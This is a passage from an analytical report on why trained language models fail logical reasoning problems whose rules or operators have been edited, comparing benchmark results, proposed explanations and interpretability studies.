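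Longer proofs give a model more chances to make an error. If it misread one rewritten rule in 25, and each misreading changed the answer, it would fail 4% of problems with one rule but about 22% of those with six (own calculation, assuming independent errors). A model could therefore do well on CRTBench's short questions and much worse on the chains that Liu and colleagues rewrote, even with the same error rate per rule.

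Reasoning effort explains much of the variation within a single test, such as GPT-5.4-mini's 25-point gain on CRTBench, but not the differences between tests. The reasoning model o3 was still unstable on long chains, and DeepSeek Reasoner changed more answers than DeepSeek Chat did (24.7%).

The studies also handle noise differently. Liu and colleagues measured it and compared it with the effect of rewriting. Gu and Chen reduced it by setting the sampling temperature to zero for every model except o4-mini, which doesn't allow that setting. Zhou and colleagues count any disagreement between the two versions as a defect, so their defect rates include changes that might also have appeared if the same prompt had been repeated.

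Label conventions affect any score that depends on a correct answer. In one CRTBench family, the premises are that every dog is a mammal and that a certain animal is a mammal, and the question is whether the animal is "necessarily" a dog. The correct answer is No, whereas in RobustLR the statement "This animal is a dog" would be labeled Unknown. A model that overlooks "necessarily" and answers "Cannot be determined" avoids the fallacy but is marked wrong. The reversed question, whether one can rule out that the animal is a dog, also has the answer No, so a model that switches from No to Yes is wrong too. GPT-5.4's consistency on this category rose from 84% to 98% with high reasoning effort, which suggests that it can usually follow the convention when it reasons before answering.

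## What failure under edits shows about learned logic

The usual case against trained rule reasoners has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A reasoner that grasps a logical operator answers correctly wherever the operator occurs.
2. The edits change only the operators in a theory or the form of its rules.
3. The models solve the original problems but fail the edited ones.
4. Therefore, the models have not grasped the operators.

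The argument is valid, so rejecting its conclusion means rejecting a premise. The premise that the models fail is well supported for the RoBERTa and T5 models of 2022, but much weaker for a model like o4-mini, which was consistent on nearly all of Gu and Chen's families. The other two premises are doubtful even for the older models.

### Missing rules and unreliable ones

The graduate students' errors on contrapositives showed that people do not meet the standard in the first premise. A reasoner can have a rule and still apply it unreliably, so the premise has to allow for occasional slips. The argument then works only if the models' errors are not slips.

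The pattern of errors can help distinguish a reasoner that slips when applying a rule from one that lacks the rule. If a reasoner slips independently in 5% of its inferences, it gets 95% of one-step problems and 86% of three-step problems right (own calculation). Slips should also become more common as distractors accumulate, differ between repeated runs, and become rarer when the model writes out its steps. A reasoner that lacks the rule should fail even the shortest problems, usually in the same way. Accuracy well below 50% on a two-label test is especially informative, because neither slips nor guesses would produce it.

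By this standard, RoBERTa-Large's errors on contrapositives were not slips, since it got only about 16% of the contraposed problems right in the study without the Unknown label. By contrast, GPT-5.4-mini's score on contrapositives rose from 72.4% to 94.5% with high reasoning effort, which suggests that it could make the inference but often failed to when it answered at once.

ProofWriter's errors on new names seem too systematic to be random slips, but it solved too many of the problems to have had no working rule. In the test by Sanyal and colleagues, it scored at least 99.7% at depths 1 to 3 with the original words, but 79.1%, 76.6% and 72.7% with new subjects. If each rule application had failed independently at the depth-1 rate, the scores at depths 2 and 3 would have been about 63% and 49% (own calculation). The slower decline suggests that ProofWriter made repeated errors in some theories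 and hardly any in others.

### What else an edit changes

The second premise is false of most of the edits, because they also change one or more of the following:

- **Length.** Adding "and round" lengthens a rule by two words. Merging two rules removes a sentence.
- **The mix of answers.** About a third of RobustLR's training problems have the answer Unknown, compared with 57% of a complete "and" family, 50% of a "not" family and 29% of an "or" family (own calculation).
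- **The inferences required.** Contraposition replaces modus ponens with modus tollens. LAVA replaced an average of 2.3 facts per problem with rules, and each replacement can add a step to the proof.
- **The combinations of facts.** An "and" edit can leave a condition half met, which apparently never happened in training.

Gaskell and colleagues recognized part of this problem. In early experiments, their attacker easily fooled the target by changing most of the sentences, but they could not tell whether the target failed because it reasoned poorly or because the input was unfamiliar. They therefore capped the number of edits. The edited theories still scored only about 68% on a measure of sentence overlap with the originals, compared with 89% and 95% for the two word-level attacks.

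A fair control would keep all of these things fixed and change only the operator. The following pair does so by exchanging "and" and "or" (devised here, not part of RobustLR):

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Charlie is tall. | Charlie is tall. |
| Rule | Erin is kind, if Charlie is tall **or** round. | Erin is kind, if Charlie is tall **and** round. |
| Rule | Erin is not kind, if Charlie is tall **and** round. | Erin is not kind, if Charlie is tall **or** round. |
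| "Erin is kind" | True | False |

Both versions contain the same words and need one application of one rule, and neither has the answer Unknown. A reasoner that treats "and" as "or" reaches a contradiction in both versions, while one that treats "or" as "and" derives nothing in either. To meet Geiger and colleagues' fairness condition, the training data would also need other theories in which only half of a rule's condition is met.

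RobustLR's contrast edits always change a rule in the proof set, so they do not show how often the extra words alone disturb the model. A simpler control would add "and round" to a distractor, which the proof does not use. If the model failed as often after that edit, the unfamiliar text would be a better explanation than the logic of "and".

Without such controls, the failures are open to at least three readings.

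### Statistical shortcuts

The model may estimate the answer from features that correlate with it instead of following the rules. Zhang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for this. They had shown with hand-set weights that BERT could represent forward chaining, so a lack of capacity can't explain its results after ordinary training. When trained on problems from the generator that fixes the answers first, BERT scored 99.9% on depth-2 problems from that generator but 53.0% on depth-2 problems from the generator that draws the rules first, although both generators cover the same space of problems.

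They also tested one shortcut directly by removing the link between the number of rules and the answer in data from the rules-first generator, for theories with up to 80 rules. BERT's accuracy on depth-6 problems from the other generator then rose from 57.3% to 68.1%, so the shortcut had been lowering its accuracy somewhat.

Removing every shortcut is impractical. Another feature that predicts the answer is the average length of the facts and rules:

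b = (number of facts + total length of the rules) / (number of facts + number of rules)

A rule's length is the number of basic sentences in it, such as "Charlie is tall". Theories with longer rules prove less, because more conditions have to hold. Zhang and colleagues found that 99.1% of the statements were true among theories with 15 facts, 58 rules and b near 2.7. To balance the answers for that combination alone, they would have had to generate at least 55.6 times as many problems.

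Shortcuts alone do not explain all of their results, however. The BERT trained on rules-first problems scored 99.3% at depth 2 on the answers-first problems, 96.0% at depth 3 and 75.0% at depth 5. A model that follows rules for a few steps and then relies on statistics would likely show this steady decline with depth (an inference made here).

### A partial procedure

On the second reading, the model does apply rules, but its procedure is incomplete. It may stop searching too soon, as Gaskell and colleagues suspected of the model LAVA attacked, or apply a rule when its condition is only partly met.

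Zhang and colleagues' hand-built network shows how small the second fault could be. Each rule has up to three conditions, with values a, b and c. A value lies between 0.8 and 1 if the theory has already proved that condition, and between 0 and 0.2 if it has not. The network then computes

10 × [ReLU(a + b + c − 2.3) − ReLU(a + b + c − 2.4)]

where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. If all three conditions hold, the sum is at least 2.4 and the result is 1. If one fails, the sum is at most 2.2 and the result is 0, so the formula computes "and". With 0.65 and 0.75 in place of 2.3 and 2.4, it would compute "or" (own calculation).

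In a network built this way, "and" and "or" differ only in a threshold. For a rule with two conditions, the sum is at least 1.6 if both hold and at most 0.4 if neither does. RobustLR's published generator produces only these two cases, so any threshold between 0.4 and 1.6 would fit the training data perfectly. If only one condition holds, the sum is between 0.8 and 1.2, and the answer depends on where training happened to set the threshold. A trained RoBERTa need not work like this network, but its training data also don't show what to answer when only one condition holds.

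### Sound logic in trained forms

The third reading, the most favourable to the models, is that a model may reason correctly but misinterpret unfamiliar sentences. For example, RuleTaker's accuracy on the crowdworkers' paraphrases rose from 66.6% to 98.8% once its training included paraphrases. ProofWriter made a correct inference about Chris when the theory contained only the necessary sentences, but replaced "Chris" with "Dave" when the theory was larger.

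It is hard to decide what counts as a trained form. Sanyal and colleagues found that T5-Large did poorly on "and" edits without negation even after training on rules with "and", which counts against defining the form as the sentence pattern. The model scored 0.30 on these edits after training without "and" or "or", 0.40 after training that added "and", and 0.34 after training with all three operators. Always answering Unknown would score 0.33.

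A rule for "and" that works only where "and" and "or" give the same result is not a sound rule for "and". A defender could reply that the form includes the facts as well, and that the models had never seen a half-met condition. This is probably true, but even this favourable reading implies that the models learned only a partial procedure for "and".

### Predictions and results

The next table shows what each reading predicts, with counts of facts and rules as the typical shortcut. The results for "and" edits and contrapositives are from RobustLR, those for deletions are from RuleTaker, and those for new names are from ProofWriter.

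| Edit | Statistical shortcuts | Partial procedure | Sound logic in trained forms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "And" added | Old answer stays, because the counts barely change | True and False items right, half-met conditions accepted | Right after training on "and" rules | 88–95% right on True and False items, 13–43% on Unknown |
| Contrapositives | Old answer stays, and is right | Unknown wherever the answer depends on a rule | Errors, in no particular direction | About 20% of True and False items right, and mostly reversed answers in the two-label study |
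| One sentence deleted | Same response to critical and irrelevant sentences | Errors when the deleted fact is far from the statement | Right, because the other sentences keep their form | 81% right for critical sentences, over 99% for irrelevant ones |
| New subjects | No change | No change | Errors in steps that use the new words | 73–79% right at depths 1 to 3, down from at least 99.7% |

Counts alone do not explain the results in any row. Adding one condition to a theory with ten facts and ten rules raises b by only 0.05 (own calculation), so a model that relied on counts would almost always repeat its old answer. It would do badly on "and" edits and perfectly on contrapositives, but the real models did better than that on "and" edits and much worse on contrapositives. This does not rule out richer shortcuts, such as comparing the "not" in the statement with the "not" in a rule.

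A partial procedure best explains the results of the "and" edits. It also fits the deletion results, because the model LAVA attacked often kept its answer when the missing fact was at the far end of a long proof. Clark and colleagues did not break down their 81% by the position of the deleted sentence, which would have tested this explanation directly.

Neither a plain forward chainer nor one that matches conditions loosely explains the reversed answers on contrapositives, since both would find no rule that concludes anything about Erin. One extra fault would explain them. LAVA's target often accepted a statement that appeared only in a rule's condition. A model with this fault, given "If Erin is not kind, then Charlie is not tall", would accept "Erin is not kind" and answer False to "Erin is kind". The same habit could therefore lie behind one of LAVA's most common successes and RobustLR's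 hardest rewrite. (The connection was made for this report, and the two results come from differently trained models.)

The results with new names partly support the view that models learn the forms they were trained on. New attributes hardly affected ProofWriter, so unfamiliar words are not always an obstacle. In a sample of 50 of its errors, from both original and renamed theories, half came from stopping too early, 30% were wrong inferences and 20% were nonsensical output. Early stopping is a procedural fault, so even this one system's errors seem to need more than one explanation.

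The table combines results from at least three trained systems, so an interpretation may hold for one but not another. Running all four tests on the same model would remove that uncertainty.

### Evidence from inside the network

Researchers may never be able to tell from answers alone which procedure a network has learned, because different procedures can produce the same answers. They can also examine the network's internal activity, or change it and see what happens to the output.

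*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) examines a six-layer transformer that was given the connections of a 16-point tree and trained to write the path from the root to a chosen endpoint. The transformer solved 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees. Its main method was to start at the endpoint and climb one connection per layer, for at most five connections.

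To check this, they replaced one component's output with its output on another tree that had the same point at the relevant distance above the goal. If the component only identifies that point, the swap should not hurt performance. For paths of up to five connections, the model kept nearly all of its performance. On longer paths, it also worked backward from other points and joined the pieces. When that was not enough, it checked whether the next points were dead ends.

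A near-perfect score can therefore come from a bounded procedure plus a rule of thumb for the cases it doesn't cover. This supports a mixed account of the failures in RobustLR and LAVA, but only by analogy, because each point in a tree has a single parent and so the tree task contains nothing like "and", "or" or "not".

Training can also produce a more general method. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports that transformers learned to find connections in graphs when the training distribution was right. For each point, the network stored the set of points reachable from it and merged these sets layer by layer. This method explained almost all examples, though the models may also have used other heuristics, and they still struggled on larger graphs. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) develops a theory of how transformers can carry out and learn depth-first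 search, which follows one path at a time and turns back at dead ends. These results address what training can find, which Zhang and colleagues left open because their construction showed only that suitable weights exist.

The internal evidence about RoBERTa is less direct. In *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models*, Pirozelli, José and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large on one logic dataset, froze it, and trained a new final classifier on another. If fine-tuning had produced a general ability to reason, the frozen network should have helped on both.

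| Frozen network | RuleTaker problems (%) | Zhang and colleagues' problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 50.0 | 61.2 |
| Fine-tuned on RuleTaker | 99.4 | 62.9 |
| Fine-tuned on Zhang and colleagues' problems | 51.0 | 92.4 |

Almost nothing the models learned transferred between RuleTaker and Zhang and colleagues' dataset, although both use simple if-then rules. Pirozelli and colleagues suggest that the models mostly learned statistical features of each dataset. But a model that had learned sound logic only for the forms it was trained on would also transfer poorly, and the two datasets differ in form. Zhang and colleagues' theories average 467 words, compared with 100 for RuleTaker, and contain unusual sentences such as "If tame, then friendly."

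The closest internal study to an edit test is from May 2026. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, prepared pairs of prompts that differed in a fact or rule, so that the correct next step in a written proof also differed. They then copied the output of selected attention heads, the components that move information between positions, from the original run into the altered one. Let Δ be the model's score for the original next step minus its score for the altered one. The effect of copying is

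Sufficiency = (Δ after copying − Δ altered) / (Δ original − Δ altered)

In a made-up example, if Δ is 4 on the original prompt, −2 on the altered one and 2.5 after copying, the heads restored 75% of the difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best 30 of 1,024 heads restored nearly all of the difference for choosing a premise or a rule. For deciding whether a rule needs another premise, a similar share of heads across the tested models restored about 60% to 85%. Switching off the main heads for all three decisions reduced the accuracy of the models' reasoning steps to almost zero on the artificial problems, while switching off random heads lowered it much less.

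These results are evidence against the idea that the models only count features, since a change to one rule affects specific components that influence the next step. They do not decide between the three readings of the 2022 failures, for several reasons:

- The models were general-purpose ones that followed worked examples and wrote out each step. RoBERTa had to answer at once.
- Nguyen and colleagues dropped pairs in which the alteration barely affected the model, because these made the measure unstable. Those are the cases in which a model ignores an edit.
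- The alteration closest to an "and" edit requires a second premise that the theory has already established. It does not test whether the model refuses to apply a rule when that premise is missing.
- Switching off a head completely can disrupt a network in unrelated ways, as they acknowledge.

A more decisive experiment would use a fine-tuned RoBERTa and the rule "Erin is kind, if Charlie is tall and round". Researchers could take the internal activity that represents "Charlie is round" from a theory that states it, and copy it into one that does not. If the model computes "and", its answer should change from Unknown to True. If it matches conditions loosely, it will have answered True already, and copying should make no difference. (The experiment was devised for this report.)

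### What success on a suite shows

A model that passes every test in a suite may still fail on edits the suite doesn't include. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on a mixture of problems from their two generators, and it scored at least 95.6% at every depth on new problems from that mixture. They then changed the answers-first generator slightly, so that statements tended to have more alternative proofs. Accuracy on depth-6 problems fell to 55.2%. Someone who had tested only the two original kinds of problem would have concluded that the model could reason over the whole problem space.

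The kind of edit matters just as much. The BERT model that Bao and colleagues tested scored 1.00 even when they combined two to five equivalence rewrites in one theory, but 0.295 when they deleted an essential rule. As with the contrapositives, the perfect score may only reflect a tendency to answer True.

Current models raise the same problem at a higher level. Six of the seven model configurations in Gu and Chen's test scored 100% on De Morgan rewrites, but only 50 families included one. Even if those families were a random sample, 50 successes out of 50 would be compatible with an error rate of almost 6% (own calculation, at 95% confidence). The problems were also short. o4-mini scored 100% on these rewrites but often changed its answer on Zhou and colleagues' harder pairs, which also included De Morgan rewrites.
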